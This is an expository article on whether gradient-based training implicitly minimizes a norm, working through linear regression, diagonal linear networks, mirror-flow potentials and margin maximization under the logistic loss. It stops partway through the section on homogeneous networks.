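# Can the implicit bias of gradient-based training be described as minimizing a norm?

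## What it means for training to minimize a norm

Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine what the network computes, until its outputs match a set of training examples. The standard method, gradient descent, repeatedly calculates how the loss (a measure of the error on the training examples) changes with each parameter, then moves all the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. Networks in practical use often have far more parameters than training examples. Many different parameter settings then fit the examples perfectly, and gradient descent ends at one of them. *Implicit bias*, or implicit regularization, is the tendency of a training procedure to end at particular solutions among those that fit the data, with no penalty added to the loss to favor them.

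In linear regression, gradient descent started from zero ends at exactly the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm, meaning the one whose parameter vector is shortest. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have looked for another norm that would describe the training of neural networks in a similar way. Whether they have found one depends on how strictly the claim is worded, and the terminology helps little. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* (2026) acknowledges that "there is no formal definition of implicit regularization".

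### Why many solutions fit the same data

Suppose the training set has one example, with input x = (1, 2) and correct output y = 2. A linear model with weights w = (w₁, w₂) predicts w₁ + 2w₂ for this input, so it fits the example exactly, with zero loss, whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 2. The weights that satisfy this equation form a line, which includes (2, 0), (0, 1), (0.4, 0.8) and (−8, 5). For a new input (1, 0), these four weight vectors predict 2, 0, 0.4 and −8, respectively.

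The same thing happens at any size. Write the n training inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs as a vector y. A linear model with d weights fits everything when Xw = y. If d is larger than n and the system is solvable, it has infinitely many solutions, because adding any vector z with Xz = 0 to one solution gives another. These are the zero-loss solutions. In a linear model the loss also has the same curvature at all of them, so neither the loss nor its curvature can be used to choose among them. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) makes this observation and also proves a counterpart for networks. A two-layer network of ReLU units (units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise) can reproduce any labels on n examples with d input numbers each, using only 2n + d weights.

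### Norms, quasi-norms and rank

A norm measures the size of a vector. It is zero only for the zero vector, it doubles when the vector doubles, and it obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms. The Euclidean norm, or ℓ2 norm, is the square root of the sum of squares. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of absolute values. Both are ℓp norms, which are computed by raising each absolute value to the power p, adding the results, and taking the p-th root.

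For p below 1 the triangle inequality fails, though only by a constant factor, and the result is a quasi-norm. With p = 1/2, for instance, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have size 1 while their sum (1, 1) has size 4, twice what the triangle inequality allows. These measures disagree about which of the four weight vectors is smallest:

| Weights | p = 2 (Euclidean) | p = 1 | p = 1/2 (quasi-norm) |
|---|---|---|---|
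| (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0.4, 0.8) | 0.89 | 1.2 | 2.33 |
| (−8, 5) | 9.43 | 13 | 25.65 |

The smallest vector on the whole line is (0.4, 0.8) by the Euclidean norm and (0, 1) by the other two. The vector (0, 1) is *sparse*, meaning that some of its entries are zero. If training minimizes a norm, the solution it reaches therefore depends on which norm it minimizes.

Neural networks store their weights in matrices, and the relevant measures of a matrix's size are based on its singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The Schatten-p norm is the p-norm of the singular values, and it is a quasi-norm when p is below 1. With p = 2 it equals the Frobenius norm, which is the Euclidean norm of all the entries, and with p = 1 it is the nuclear norm, also called the trace norm.

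A matrix with singular values 3 and 1 has the same nuclear norm, 4, as one with singular values 4 and 0. The Frobenius norm is smaller for the first matrix (3.16 against 4), and the Schatten-1/2 quasi-norm is smaller for the second (4 against 7.46). Lowering p in the Schatten-p family therefore favours matrices of low rank. Rank is neither a norm nor a quasi-norm, because doubling a matrix leaves its rank unchanged.

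### The proof for linear regression

With half the squared error as the loss, the gradient for the single example above is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 2) times the input vector (1, 2), so every update moves the weights along (1, 2). Starting from (0, 0) with a step size of 0.1, the weights go to (0.2, 0.4), then (0.3, 0.6), then (0.35, 0.7), and the prediction goes to 1, 1.5, then 1.75. The weights always have the form a·(1, 2), and the only point of that form with zero loss has 5a = 2. Training therefore converges to (0.4, 0.8), the zero-loss solution with the smallest Euclidean norm.

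The general proof has the same parts.

1. With n examples, the gradient of the squared loss is a weighted sum of the input vectors, the weights being the current errors. Every update is such a sum. If w starts at zero, it stays in the span of the inputs, the set of all their weighted sums.
2. Suppose training reaches a zero-loss solution w\*. Any other zero-loss solution equals w\* + z for some nonzero z with Xz = 0. That equation makes z perpendicular to every input vector, and so perpendicular to w\*, which is a sum of input vectors.
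3. By Pythagoras, the squared length of w\* + z is the squared length of w\* plus the squared length of z. Every other zero-loss solution is therefore longer than w\*.

Step 2 assumes that training reaches zero loss. It does in this model, which is easiest to see with *gradient flow*, the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small. The parameters then follow a smooth curve whose velocity is minus the gradient, and the errors shrink exponentially. In the example, the error at time t is −2e^(−5t). Much of the theory of implicit bias concerns gradient flow because it is easier to analyse than gradient descent with finite steps.

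A different starting point can change the solution. From (1, 0), the weights can move only along (1, 2), and they meet the line at (1.2, 0.4), the zero-loss solution nearest to (1, 0). Training therefore minimizes the distance to the start, which equals the norm when the start is zero. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) showed that, as long as training converges to zero loss, this result holds for any step size and when each gradient is computed on a random subset of examples. It also holds with momentum (carrying over part of the previous step) if the start is zero, and with any loss that has a single finite minimum in place of the squared error.

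Adding a penalty to the loss can also lead to the same point. Ridge regression minimizes the loss plus λ/2 times the squared Euclidean norm, and in the example its solution is 2/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). With λ = 1 that is (0.33, 0.67), which does not fit the data exactly. As λ shrinks to zero, the solution moves to (0.4, 0.8). Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves this for every solvable linear system, but warns that the match between gradient descent and ridge regression is special to the linear, Euclidean case. In that case, gradient descent from zero behaves as if someone had added an infinitely weak Euclidean penalty, and researchers hoped to extend this description to networks.

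### Where the hope for a norm came from

The hope goes back to an experiment by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014). They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST (images of handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), without explicit regularization, and kept adding hidden units. On MNIST, 32 units were enough to bring the training error to zero. According to the textbook account, more units should then have led to overfitting, but the error on unseen images kept falling. It still fell when they relabelled the data so that a small network could fit them all and then made five percent of the labels random.

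They proposed that optimization was steering toward a solution of low "complexity" in some sense, "perhaps norm". They argued for a norm by analogy with matrix factorization, which writes a matrix W as a product of two others. Limiting the number of hidden units in a network without nonlinear activations limits the rank of W. Penalizing the squared entries of the two factors amounts to penalizing the nuclear norm of W, and in matrix factorization this had often worked better than limiting the rank. The analogy later led to a conjecture, since refuted, that gradient descent on such a product minimizes the nuclear norm even without a penalty.

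The other half of the motivation came from Zhang and colleagues, who trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 with every label replaced by a random one and found that the networks still fitted the training set. A small version of the Inception network reached 100% training accuracy on random labels but 9.78% accuracy on test images, about what guessing achieves. With the true labels and no explicit regularization, the same architecture reached 85.75% on test images. Because these networks can memorize random labels, limited capacity can't explain why they do well on new images, so attention turned to how training selects among the solutions that fit the data. Zhang and colleagues also gave the span argument for linear models and fitted the MNIST labels exactly with a minimum-norm kernel model (a linear model on transformed inputs), which had a test error of only 1.2%.

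They also found that a smaller norm does not always mean better performance on new data, which later papers sometimes overlooked. After a different preprocessing of the images, the test error of the MNIST model halved to 0.6%, while the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. A norm might therefore describe exactly which solution training selects, yet be of little use in predicting how well that solution does on new data. Even so, Razin and Cohen (2020) called a characterization by norms a "widespread hope" in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, which set out to refute it for matrix factorization.

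### The general claim, from strong to weak

Vardi (2022), in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, states the aim in a form that covers linear regression and the broader results researchers hoped for. The claim is that there exists a penalty function R of the model's parameters θ such that, whenever training converges to a zero-loss solution θ\*, θ\* minimizes R among all zero-loss solutions. A network without nonlinear activations computes a linear function however many layers it has, so R can measure that function instead of the separate layers.

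For classifiers trained with the logistic loss, the claim has to be about the direction in which the weights grow, because the loss approaches zero only as the weights grow without limit.

The claim is strong because the same R has to work for every training set. Researchers have proposed several weaker versions, listed below from strongest to weakest.

1. R is one fixed norm or quasi-norm. Linear regression from a zero start satisfies this version, and the nuclear norm conjecture was an instance of it for matrix factorization.
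2. R is any fixed function of the parameters. It need not scale with its argument or obey a triangle inequality, so rank becomes a candidate.
3. R may depend on the architecture, the initialization or the optimizer, though still not on the data.
4. R may depend on the training data as well.
5. R is minimized only up to a constant factor: the solution that training reaches has a penalty at most, say, twice the smallest possible.

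The fifth version loosens the word "minimizes" and leaves R alone, so one can combine it with any of the others.

Even linear regression needs the third version if training starts anywhere other than zero, because R is then the distance to the starting point. R also depends on the optimizer. Mirror descent is a variant of gradient descent that measures the length of a step with a convex function, called the potential, instead of Euclidean distance. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that for linear models, mirror descent ends at the zero-loss solution with the smallest potential if it starts at the potential's minimum. For example, if the potential is the sum of w log w − w over the weights and training starts at (1, 1), mirror descent ends at approximately (0.78, 0.61) on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 2, whereas gradient descent from zero ended at (0.4, 0.8).

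Each such dependence is legitimate, but it means we must know more about the training run before we can determine R and make a prediction. For some optimizers we must know a lot. Natural gradient descent, which rescales each step by a local measure of distance, ends at different solutions for different step sizes, and so does mirror descent with one common form of momentum. We also can't always infer R from the design of the algorithm. Steepest descent in a given norm need not minimize that norm, although gradient descent, which is steepest descent in the Euclidean norm, does minimize the Euclidean norm. Gunasekar and colleagues found a counterexample with three weights, in which steepest descent in the p-norm with p = 4/3 did not minimize that norm even with infinitely small steps.

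Interest in the two weakest versions grew out of a negative result. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that for a single ReLU unit no function of the weights, apart from a trivial one, satisfies the claim exactly. Their proof holds the architecture, the starting point and the optimizer fixed, so the result also applies to the third version. They identified two remaining options, which are to let R depend on the data "in some simple way" or to accept an approximate answer. They also proved an approximate result for a single ReLU unit. When gradient flow from zero converges to a zero-loss solution, the Euclidean norm of that solution is at most twice the smallest possible.

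A factor of two is enough for standard guarantees about performance on new data, which need only a bound on the norm, but it describes the solution only loosely. In the two-weight example, it would allow every point on the line with norm up to 1.79, and these points give predictions from −0.99 to 1.79 for the new input (1, 0). Another approach is to keep R simple and restrict the data. Vardi's survey reports that if all the training inputs are perpendicular to one another, gradient flow on two-layer ReLU networks, from suitable starting points, does minimize the Euclidean norm of the parameters. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) extends this line of work to inputs with sufficiently many dimensions. It gives exact expressions for models of one or two ReLU units and measures how far their solutions lie from the minimum-norm one. These exact results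 still cover only one or two units, which suggests that the problem is hard.

### When the claim says nothing

If R may depend on the data in any way, the claim is true of every deterministic training procedure, so we learn nothing about a procedure from it. Vardi and Shamir point this out in a footnote. For any dataset, we can run the training and define R to be 0 at the solution it returns and 1 everywhere else. In the example above, R is 0 at (0.4, 0.8) and 1 at every other pair of weights. Training minimizes this R, and would do so even if the procedure always returned the worst available solution. We need to know the solution before we can define R, and R doesn't help us predict the solution for another dataset.

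A constant R is empty for the opposite reason. Every zero-loss solution minimizes a constant, so the claim holds and excludes nothing. (This is the trivial exception in the theorem on the ReLU unit.)

Dauber, Feder and colleagues (2020), in *Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?*, faced the same problem and observed that "almost any plausible algorithm can be said to be implicitly biased" on a given distribution of data. To keep the question meaningful, they required that a penalty have a minimum of zero, that it not be constant away from the origin, and that a point with a high penalty keep a high penalty when moved slightly. The last condition excludes functions such as one that is 0 almost everywhere and 1 on a thin scatter of points that training never visits. The 0-or-1 penalty of the previous example satisfies all three conditions, as long as the solution is not the origin. A separate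 restriction excludes it, because they let the penalty depend on the distribution of the examples but not on the particular sample that the algorithm receives.

The practical standard is that R should let us predict the result of training without running it. The Euclidean norm meets this standard in linear regression because, for any X and y, solving n linear equations gives the weights that gradient descent would reach. A data-dependent R can also meet it if its rule for using the data is much simpler than the training itself. How much simpler it must be is a matter of judgment, and there is no generally accepted threshold.

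One can also test a proposed R by experiment. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* for features of training such as dropout, which randomly switches off units, and early stopping, which ends training before the loss has converged. They assume that the trained weights minimize the loss plus an unknown penalty from a chosen family, and they find the penalty in that family whose gradient best cancels the gradient of the loss. This gives one equation per weight, so the penalty can have at most as many adjustable constants as the model has weights. They then retrain without the feature, add the estimated penalty to the loss, and check whether training produces the same weights. They caution that a close fit between the gradients does not by itself show that the penalty would reproduce the model.

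At the ridge solution (0.33, 0.67), the gradient of the loss is −(0.33, 0.67), and a Euclidean penalty cancels it when λ = 1, the value that produced the solution. At (0.4, 0.8), the gradient of the loss is zero, so the same calculation gives λ = 0, even though this is the zero-loss solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. Estimating a penalty from the final gradient therefore works where training stops short of zero loss, but it does not detect a norm that determines which zero-loss solution training reaches. The retraining step still applies to zero-loss solutions. We add a candidate R to the loss with a very small coefficient, minimize the sum, and check whether the result approaches the solution that unpenalized training found.

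## Diagonal linear networks, where an exact penalty exists

Linear regression trains the weights w directly. A *diagonal linear network* uses the same linear predictor but writes each weight as w_i = u_i² − v_i² and trains u and v instead. It has this name because it amounts to a two-layer network without nonlinear activations in which each hidden unit reads only one input number. The model can still represent every linear function, so the zero-loss solutions for w are the same as in linear regression, but gradient descent ends at a different one. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) solved this model and found the penalty function that gradient flow minimizes.

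Every u_i and v_i starts at the same positive number α, the initialization scale, so every w_i starts at zero. Subtracting v_i² allows negative weights. It also lets training start from w = 0. With w_i = u_i² alone, w = 0 would require u = 0, where the gradient vanishes and the weights never change.

### Solving the gradient flow

Take one training example with input x and output y, and let r be the current error, the prediction minus y. With half the squared error as the loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to w_i is r·x_i. The chain rule multiplies it by 2u_i for u_i and by −2v_i for v_i, so gradient flow obeys

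du_i/dt = −2r·x_i·u_i and dv_i/dt = 2r·x_i·v_i.

Each parameter grows or shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so the solutions are exponentials. If λ stands for −4 times the integral of r over the whole of training, then at the end u_i = α·e^(λx_i/2) and v_i = α·e^(−λx_i/2). Squaring and subtracting gives

w_i = α²(e^(λx_i) − e^(−λx_i)) = 2α² sinh(λx_i).

In ordinary linear regression the corresponding formula was w_i = a·x_i. Here too, the zero-loss requirement determines the one unknown number, λ. For the running example, x = (1, 2) and y = 2, λ must satisfy 2α² sinh(λ) + 4α² sinh(2λ) = 2. Solving this for several initialization scales gives the following endpoints.

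| α² | Weights at the end of training | ℓ1 norm | Euclidean norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| very large | (0.40, 0.80) | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| 1 | (0.39, 0.80) | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | (0.26, 0.87) | 1.13 | 0.91 |
| 0.01 | (0.10, 0.95) | 1.05 | 0.96 |
| 0.001 | (0.03, 0.98) | 1.02 | 0.98 |
| limit at zero | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

When α is large, a small λ is enough to fit the data. Then sinh(λx_i) is close to λx_i, so the endpoint is nearly the one from linear regression. When α is small, λ has to be large. The second weight is then about e^λ times the first, so almost all of the fit comes from the weight with the larger input. As α shrinks, the endpoint moves from the zero-loss solution with the smallest Euclidean norm to the one with the smallest ℓ1 norm, which is sparse.

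### The penalty

To find the penalty, we can work backwards from the endpoint. If w minimizes a smooth function R along the line x·w = y, the gradient of R at w must be perpendicular to the line, which makes it a multiple of x. Training ends where arcsinh(w_i/2α²) = λx_i. A function whose derivative with respect to w_i is arcsinh(w_i/2α²) therefore meets the condition, and integrating gives the formula that Woodworth and colleagues proved:

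Q_α(w) = α² Σ q(w_i/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

Because arcsinh is increasing, Q_α is strictly convex, and the point that meets the condition is its only minimum on the line. With several examples, λx_i becomes a weighted sum of the i-th entries of all the inputs, and the rest of the argument is the same. The theorem assumes that training reaches zero loss. Later work removed this assumption for regression.

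Q_α depends on the initialization scale and not on the data. Given any X and y, we can find the endpoint of training by minimizing a convex function instead of training the network, which is what we wanted from a penalty function.

The penalty is not a norm, and between the limits no norm or quasi-norm can replace it. If training minimized a norm or quasi-norm, doubling the output y would double the selected solution, because it would double every candidate solution and its norm. With α² = 0.1, raising y from 2 to 4 moves the endpoint from (0.26, 0.87) to (0.40, 1.80), whereas twice the first point is (0.53, 1.74). A norm with ties along part of the line of solutions could allow both points for this one input, but no norm has the required ties for every input. Only the size of the weights relative to α² matters, so the same α can be large for one set of labels and small for another.

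The shape of q explains this. Near zero, q(z) is about z²/4, like a squared Euclidean norm, so doubling z multiplies it by almost 4. For large z, it is close to z·ln z − z + 2, an entropy-like function. Doubling z from 1,000 to 2,000 multiplies q by 2.23, compared with exactly 2 for the ℓ1 norm.

The logarithm also makes the ℓ1 limit hard to reach. Q_α divided by ln(1/α²) equals the ℓ1 norm plus an error that shrinks only as 1/ln(1/α²). Woodworth and colleagues showed that a polynomially large α is enough to get close to the Euclidean solution, while some problems need an exponentially small α to get close to the ℓ1 solution. The running example is an easy case because one input is twice the other, so the first weight is roughly α once α is small. If the input is (1, 1.1) and the output is 1.1, the solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm is again (0, 1), but the first weight falls to 0.01 only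 when α is about 10⁻¹¹. Nobody trains from such a small initialization, which Woodworth and colleagues suggest is why experiments on matrix factorization had trouble showing the limiting behavior.

### What else the penalty depends on

Q_α differs from the distance that u and v have to travel, even though training in linear regression does minimize the distance from the start. With α² = 0.1, the zero-loss setting of u and v nearest to the start gives weights of about (0.17, 0.91), but gradient flow ends at (0.26, 0.87). Minimizing Q_α and minimizing the distance agree in the limits of very large and very small α, but the distance approaches the ℓ1 norm much faster than Q_α does as α shrinks.

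When α is large, starting the coordinates at different values gives a Euclidean norm that weights them unequally. In the limit of small α, the penalty is the ℓ1 norm whatever their relative sizes. A related version of the model replaces each u_i² with a product of two separately trained parameters. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that starting these two factors at unequal sizes moves training toward the Euclidean limit, as a larger α does. In its simulations with a sparse target, error was lowest when the factors started equal.

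Woodworth and colleagues extended the analysis to networks of D layers by replacing the squares with D-th powers. The limits stay the same for every D of 2 or more, but from D = 3 a polynomially small α is enough to approach the ℓ1 solution. Adding an explicit penalty on the squared parameters amounts to penalizing the ℓp quasi-norm of w with p = 2/D. For D = 3 or more, an infinitely weak explicit penalty and a very small initialization therefore favor different solutions. In linear regression from a zero start, by contrast, the weak penalty and unpenalized training gave the same solution.

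The choice of α affects how well the model does on new data. Suppose only k of the d true weights are nonzero. The solution with the smallest ℓ1 norm then needs on the order of k·log d random examples to do well on new inputs, while the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm needs on the order of d. A small α helps here because it favors the ℓ1 solution, but it also makes training slow at first, since the weights start near u = v = 0, where the gradient vanishes.

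Woodworth and colleagues saw a similar effect of scale in networks for which they had no formula. They trained a two-layer ReLU network with 5,000 hidden units on MNIST after multiplying a standard random initialization by α. The test error was about 1.4% for α up to 2 and about 2.4% for α of 50 or more, although every network fitted the training set perfectly. The experiment suggests that initialization scale matters in ordinary networks, but it isn't evidence that they minimize a penalty function.

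### When a parametrization has a potential

The result for diagonal networks is a special case of a result about mirror flow, the limit of mirror descent with infinitely small steps. In mirror flow with potential R, the gradient of R at w moves with velocity −∇L(w), where L is the loss. For a linear model, if the gradient of R starts at zero, it stays a weighted sum of the inputs, so the endpoint minimizes R among the zero-loss solutions, as it does for mirror descent. To find a penalty for a parametrization, it is enough to show that w follows a mirror flow.

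Any parametrization can be written as w = G(θ), where θ denotes the trained parameters. Under gradient flow on θ, the weights move with velocity −M∇L(w), where M = JJᵀ and J is the Jacobian of G (the matrix of derivatives of w with respect to θ). This is a mirror flow only if the inverse of M is the matrix of second derivatives of R. M must therefore depend only on w during training, even though many settings of θ give the same w.

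In the diagonal network, M is diagonal with entries 4(u_i² + v_i²). The product u_i·v_i stays at α² because one factor shrinks at the same relative rate as the other grows. Since (u_i² + v_i²)² = w_i² + 4α⁴, the entry equals 4√(w_i² + 4α⁴), which depends only on w_i and α. Integrating the entry's reciprocal twice gives a quarter of Q_α.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models*, found a general condition under which this works. Let g_i be the gradient of w_i with respect to θ, and H_i the matrix of its second derivatives. The parametrization is *commuting* if, for every pair i and j and at every θ,

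H_j·g_i − H_i·g_j = 0.

The left side is the *Lie bracket* of the two gradients. When it is zero everywhere, moving along g_i for time s and then along g_j for time t leads to the same place as making the moves in the opposite order.

At every moment, gradient flow on θ combines such moves in proportions set by the derivatives of the loss. If their order never matters, the position at any time depends only on the total movement along each g_i. Li and colleagues proved that, in that case, these totals are the gradient of a convex function of w, called the potential, as mirror flow requires. Their theorem also requires the g_i to be linearly independent and places a technical condition on where the moves are defined. The potential depends on the parametrization and the starting point, but not on the loss or the dataset. Li and colleagues also proved that training converges to a zero-loss solution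 for regression with w = u² − v², which Woodworth and colleagues had assumed.

The parametrization w_i = u_i² − v_i² satisfies the condition. The gradient g_i is nonzero only in the u_i and v_i coordinates, and H_j is zero in those coordinates when j differs from i, so both products are zero.

The condition fails for matrices of the form W = UUᵀ. In the smallest case, U is a single column (a, b), and the entries a² and ab of W have gradients (2a, 0) and (b, a). Starting from (1, 0), moving along the first gradient until a doubles gives (2, 0), and then moving along the second for a time ln 2 gives (2.5, 1.5). In the opposite order, the parameters go to (1.25, 0.75) and then to (2.5, 0.75). The lower right entry of W, which is b², ends at 2.25 in the first order and 0.56 in the second. The bracket of the two gradients is (−2b, 2a), which is zero only when a and b are both zero.

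A parametrization that fails to commute might still produce a mirror flow, so Li and colleagues also looked for a necessary condition. If every starting point has a potential that works for all losses, including losses that switch during training, then every bracket, including brackets of brackets, must point in a direction that leaves w unchanged to first order. UUᵀ violates this condition however many columns U has, so from some starting points no single potential describes its training under all these losses.

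The necessary condition is weaker than commuting because it only requires the brackets to have no effect on w, not to be zero. Li and colleagues conjecture that it is also sufficient but do not prove it. They do show that the two conditions are equivalent when the set of parameter settings that training can reach from a given start has the same number of dimensions as w.

The negative result about UUᵀ rules out a mirror flow. Training with one fixed loss could still end at the minimum of some R for another reason, and this is tested separately for matrix factorization.

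Commuting is also a narrow condition. *Implicit Regularization for Group Sparsity* (2023) studies a small change to a diagonal network, w_i = u²·v_i, where all weights in a group share the same u. The gradients of two weights in one group then no longer commute, and for some initialization no potential exists. Conversely, Li and colleagues proved that every mirror flow with a smooth potential comes from some parametrization that commutes on the set that training can reach. The proof uses Nash's embedding theorem, a geometric result about placing curved spaces inside flat ones, and gives no practical way to construct the parametrization. Every natural example they knew of treats the weights separately, at most after a fixed linear change of coordinates. They left open whether any other kind can commute on a full region of parameter space.

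### Extensions to other networks and optimizers

Liang and Montúfar (2024), in *Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow for Shallow Neural Networks in Univariate Regression*, obtained exact penalties for a two-layer network with nonlinear units and one input number, in the limit of infinitely many hidden units. They applied mirror flow directly to the network's parameters. For a broad class of potentials, the result is the same as for ordinary gradient flow. Let h be the change in the network's function during training. With ReLU units, training minimizes the integral of h″(x)²/p(x), where p is the density of the random initial biases, plus two terms that mainly control the slope of h. The same curvature therefore adds less to the integral where more units have their kinks.

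If the potential is rescaled along with the number of hidden units, the choice of potential does affect the outcome. For units that compute the absolute value of their input, a function derived from the potential then replaces the squared curvature, and the penalty is in general not a norm. The potentials that Liang and Montúfar allow include the function q from the diagonal network, up to constants. In both settings each parameter barely moves during training, and the description in terms of curvature also requires the input to be a single number, so it does not cover networks of ordinary width that learn new features.

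Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026), in *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, changed the optimizer instead, studying a family that ranges from gradient flow to sign descent. Sign descent uses only the sign of each parameter's gradient, so every parameter moves at the same speed. They treat it as a stand-in for Adam, a widely used optimizer that adapts each parameter's step size. For weights that are products of separately trained parameters, they derived a potential for the motion of w. When the product has two factors and the start is suitably balanced, the potential's second derivative is 1/√(4|w|^q + λ²), where q is 2 for gradient flow and 1 for sign descent, and λ here measures the imbalance between the factors at the start.

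This potential yields a penalty only for gradient flow. Under sign descent, the gradient of the potential moves with the signs of ∇L(w), and a vector of signs is generally not a weighted sum of the inputs, so the first step of the proof fails. Jacobs and colleagues cite Gunasekar and colleagues' earlier result on steepest descent and conclude that no comparable characterization of the endpoint is possible. They use the potential to study how quickly training leaves the region near zero, and leave non-diagonal models and training with finite, noisy steps to future work. Noise and large steps change the endpoint even in the diagonal network under ordinary gradient descent.

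One positive result for networks that aren't diagonal concerns a two-layer linear network in which every hidden unit receives every input. Its weights are w = Va, where V is the first-layer matrix and a is the second-layer vector. In *Optimization by Reparametrization*, Vega, Molinari and colleagues (2026) assume a balanced start, meaning that VᵀV = aaᵀ. M then depends only on w, and w can move twice as fast along its own direction as across it. No potential has second derivatives that match the inverse of M. But if we multiply that inverse by √‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean norm, the potential (2/3)‖w‖^(3/2) matches it. This factor changes the speed of training but not its path, so the endpoint stays the same.

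Vega and colleagues took this potential from earlier work and proved that training converges if the starting loss is lower than the loss at w = 0. The endpoint minimizes the potential plus a linear correction that depends on the starting weights. As those weights shrink toward zero, the correction vanishes and the endpoint approaches the zero-loss solution with the smallest Euclidean norm. In the running example that solution is (0.4, 0.8), while the diagonal network approaches (0, 1) from a small start. The two networks represent the same linear functions and train on the same data, so their solutions differ only because of how the layers connect.

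The balanced start is essential here. *Intrinsic training dynamics of deep neural networks* (2025) looks for weaker conditions, under which the motion of w depends only on w and the initial parameters but need not be a mirror flow. Without a potential, however, the argument that produced a penalty for the diagonal network does not apply. In the single-author preprint *When Parameter Gradient Flows Close in Representation Space*, Tao (2026) reports that even this weaker property is rare in products of two matrices. If the inner dimension exceeds both outer ones and the initial entries come from a continuous random distribution, then with probability one the motion of the product depends on how the product is split between the two factors, except when the product is a single number. This result covers only exact descriptions that hold for every loss, and Tao notes that an approximate description,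 or a simpler one for a particular loss, could still exist.

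## Classifiers trained with the logistic loss, and the margin

The exact penalties for linear regression and diagonal networks apply when training converges to a point where the model reproduces every output. Classifiers usually train with the logistic loss, and their training has no such endpoint. A linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x, and the true label y is +1 or −1. The classifier's *score* on an example is y(w·x), which is positive when the prediction is correct. The loss on an example with score q is ln(1 + e^(−q)), which is close to e^(−q) when q is large.

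The logistic loss is positive for every finite score. If some w gives every training example a positive score, the data are *linearly separable*. Scaling up such a w brings the loss as close to zero as we like, so no finite w minimizes it. Gradient descent with a small enough step drives the loss toward zero while the weights grow without limit. But the predictions depend only on the direction of w, so we can ask in which direction the weights grow.

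### The maximum-margin direction

The *margin* of w is its smallest score on the training set divided by the norm of w. We can rescale any w that separates the data until its smallest score is 1, and its margin is then 1/‖w‖. The direction with the largest margin is therefore the direction of the w with the smallest norm among those whose scores are all at least 1. Maximizing the margin is thus a form of norm minimization, with "all scores at least 1" as the constraint in place of "zero loss".

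In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent converges to the maximum-margin direction for the Euclidean norm on every linearly separable dataset. The result holds from any starting point and for any step size below a threshold that depends on the data. It requires a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss. Losses with polynomial tails lead to other directions.

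The proof relies on the fact that the examples with the smallest scores come to dominate the gradient. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 2) and (3, 3), both with label +1. The shortest w with scores of at least 1 is (0.2, 0.4), which gives scores of 1 and 1.8. At ten times these weights, the scores are 10 and 18, so the second example's coefficient in the gradient is about 3,000 (e⁸) times smaller than the first's. In the limit, the weights point along a non-negative combination of the closest examples, and for a linear classifier this condition identifies the maximum-margin direction.

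When (1, 2) is the only training example, every update moves the weights along (1, 2), as in regression. From a start at (1, 0), the weights are (1 + a, 2a). Under the logistic loss, a grows without limit, so the direction of the weights approaches (1, 2) despite the start, whereas in regression the same start changed the solution permanently.

The effect of the starting weights fades very slowly, however. When the loss in this example has fallen to one millionth, the weights are about (3.56, 5.13), so the second is 1.44 times the first, compared with 2 times in the maximum-margin direction. For the ratio to reach 1.9, the loss would have to fall to about 2 × 10⁻⁴². Soudry and colleagues showed that for almost every dataset, the distance between the direction of the weights and the maximum-margin direction shrinks as 1/log t after t steps, while the loss shrinks as 1/t.

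Validation loss can therefore be a misleading guide to when to stop training. As the weights grow, the loss on any misclassified held-out example grows too, even while the direction of the weights improves. Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, and between epochs 50 and 4,000 its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while its validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Their theorem does not cover such a network, so the experiment shows only that the same pattern occurs there.

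The norm also depends on how we write the model. If we add an intercept b by appending a constant 1 to every input, gradient descent minimizes ‖w‖² + b². The textbook support vector machine also maximizes the margin but penalizes only ‖w‖², so the two methods can give different boundaries.

### Homogeneous networks

A network is *homogeneous* of order L if multiplying all its parameters by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^L. For example, doubling both v and w in the unit v·max(0, w·x) multiplies its output by four. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, and L is their number of layers. Scaling all the parameters of such a network by a positive number doesn't change its predictions, so again only their direction matters.

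Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended the margin result to homogeneous networks. They assume that at some time t₀ the network already classifies every training example correctly, which they state as a bound on the loss. If the loss is the sum of e^(−q) over the examples, where q is an example's score, then a loss below 1 means that every term is below 1 and every score is positive. The theorem therefore describes training after the network has fitted the data, and does not explain how the network came to fit them.

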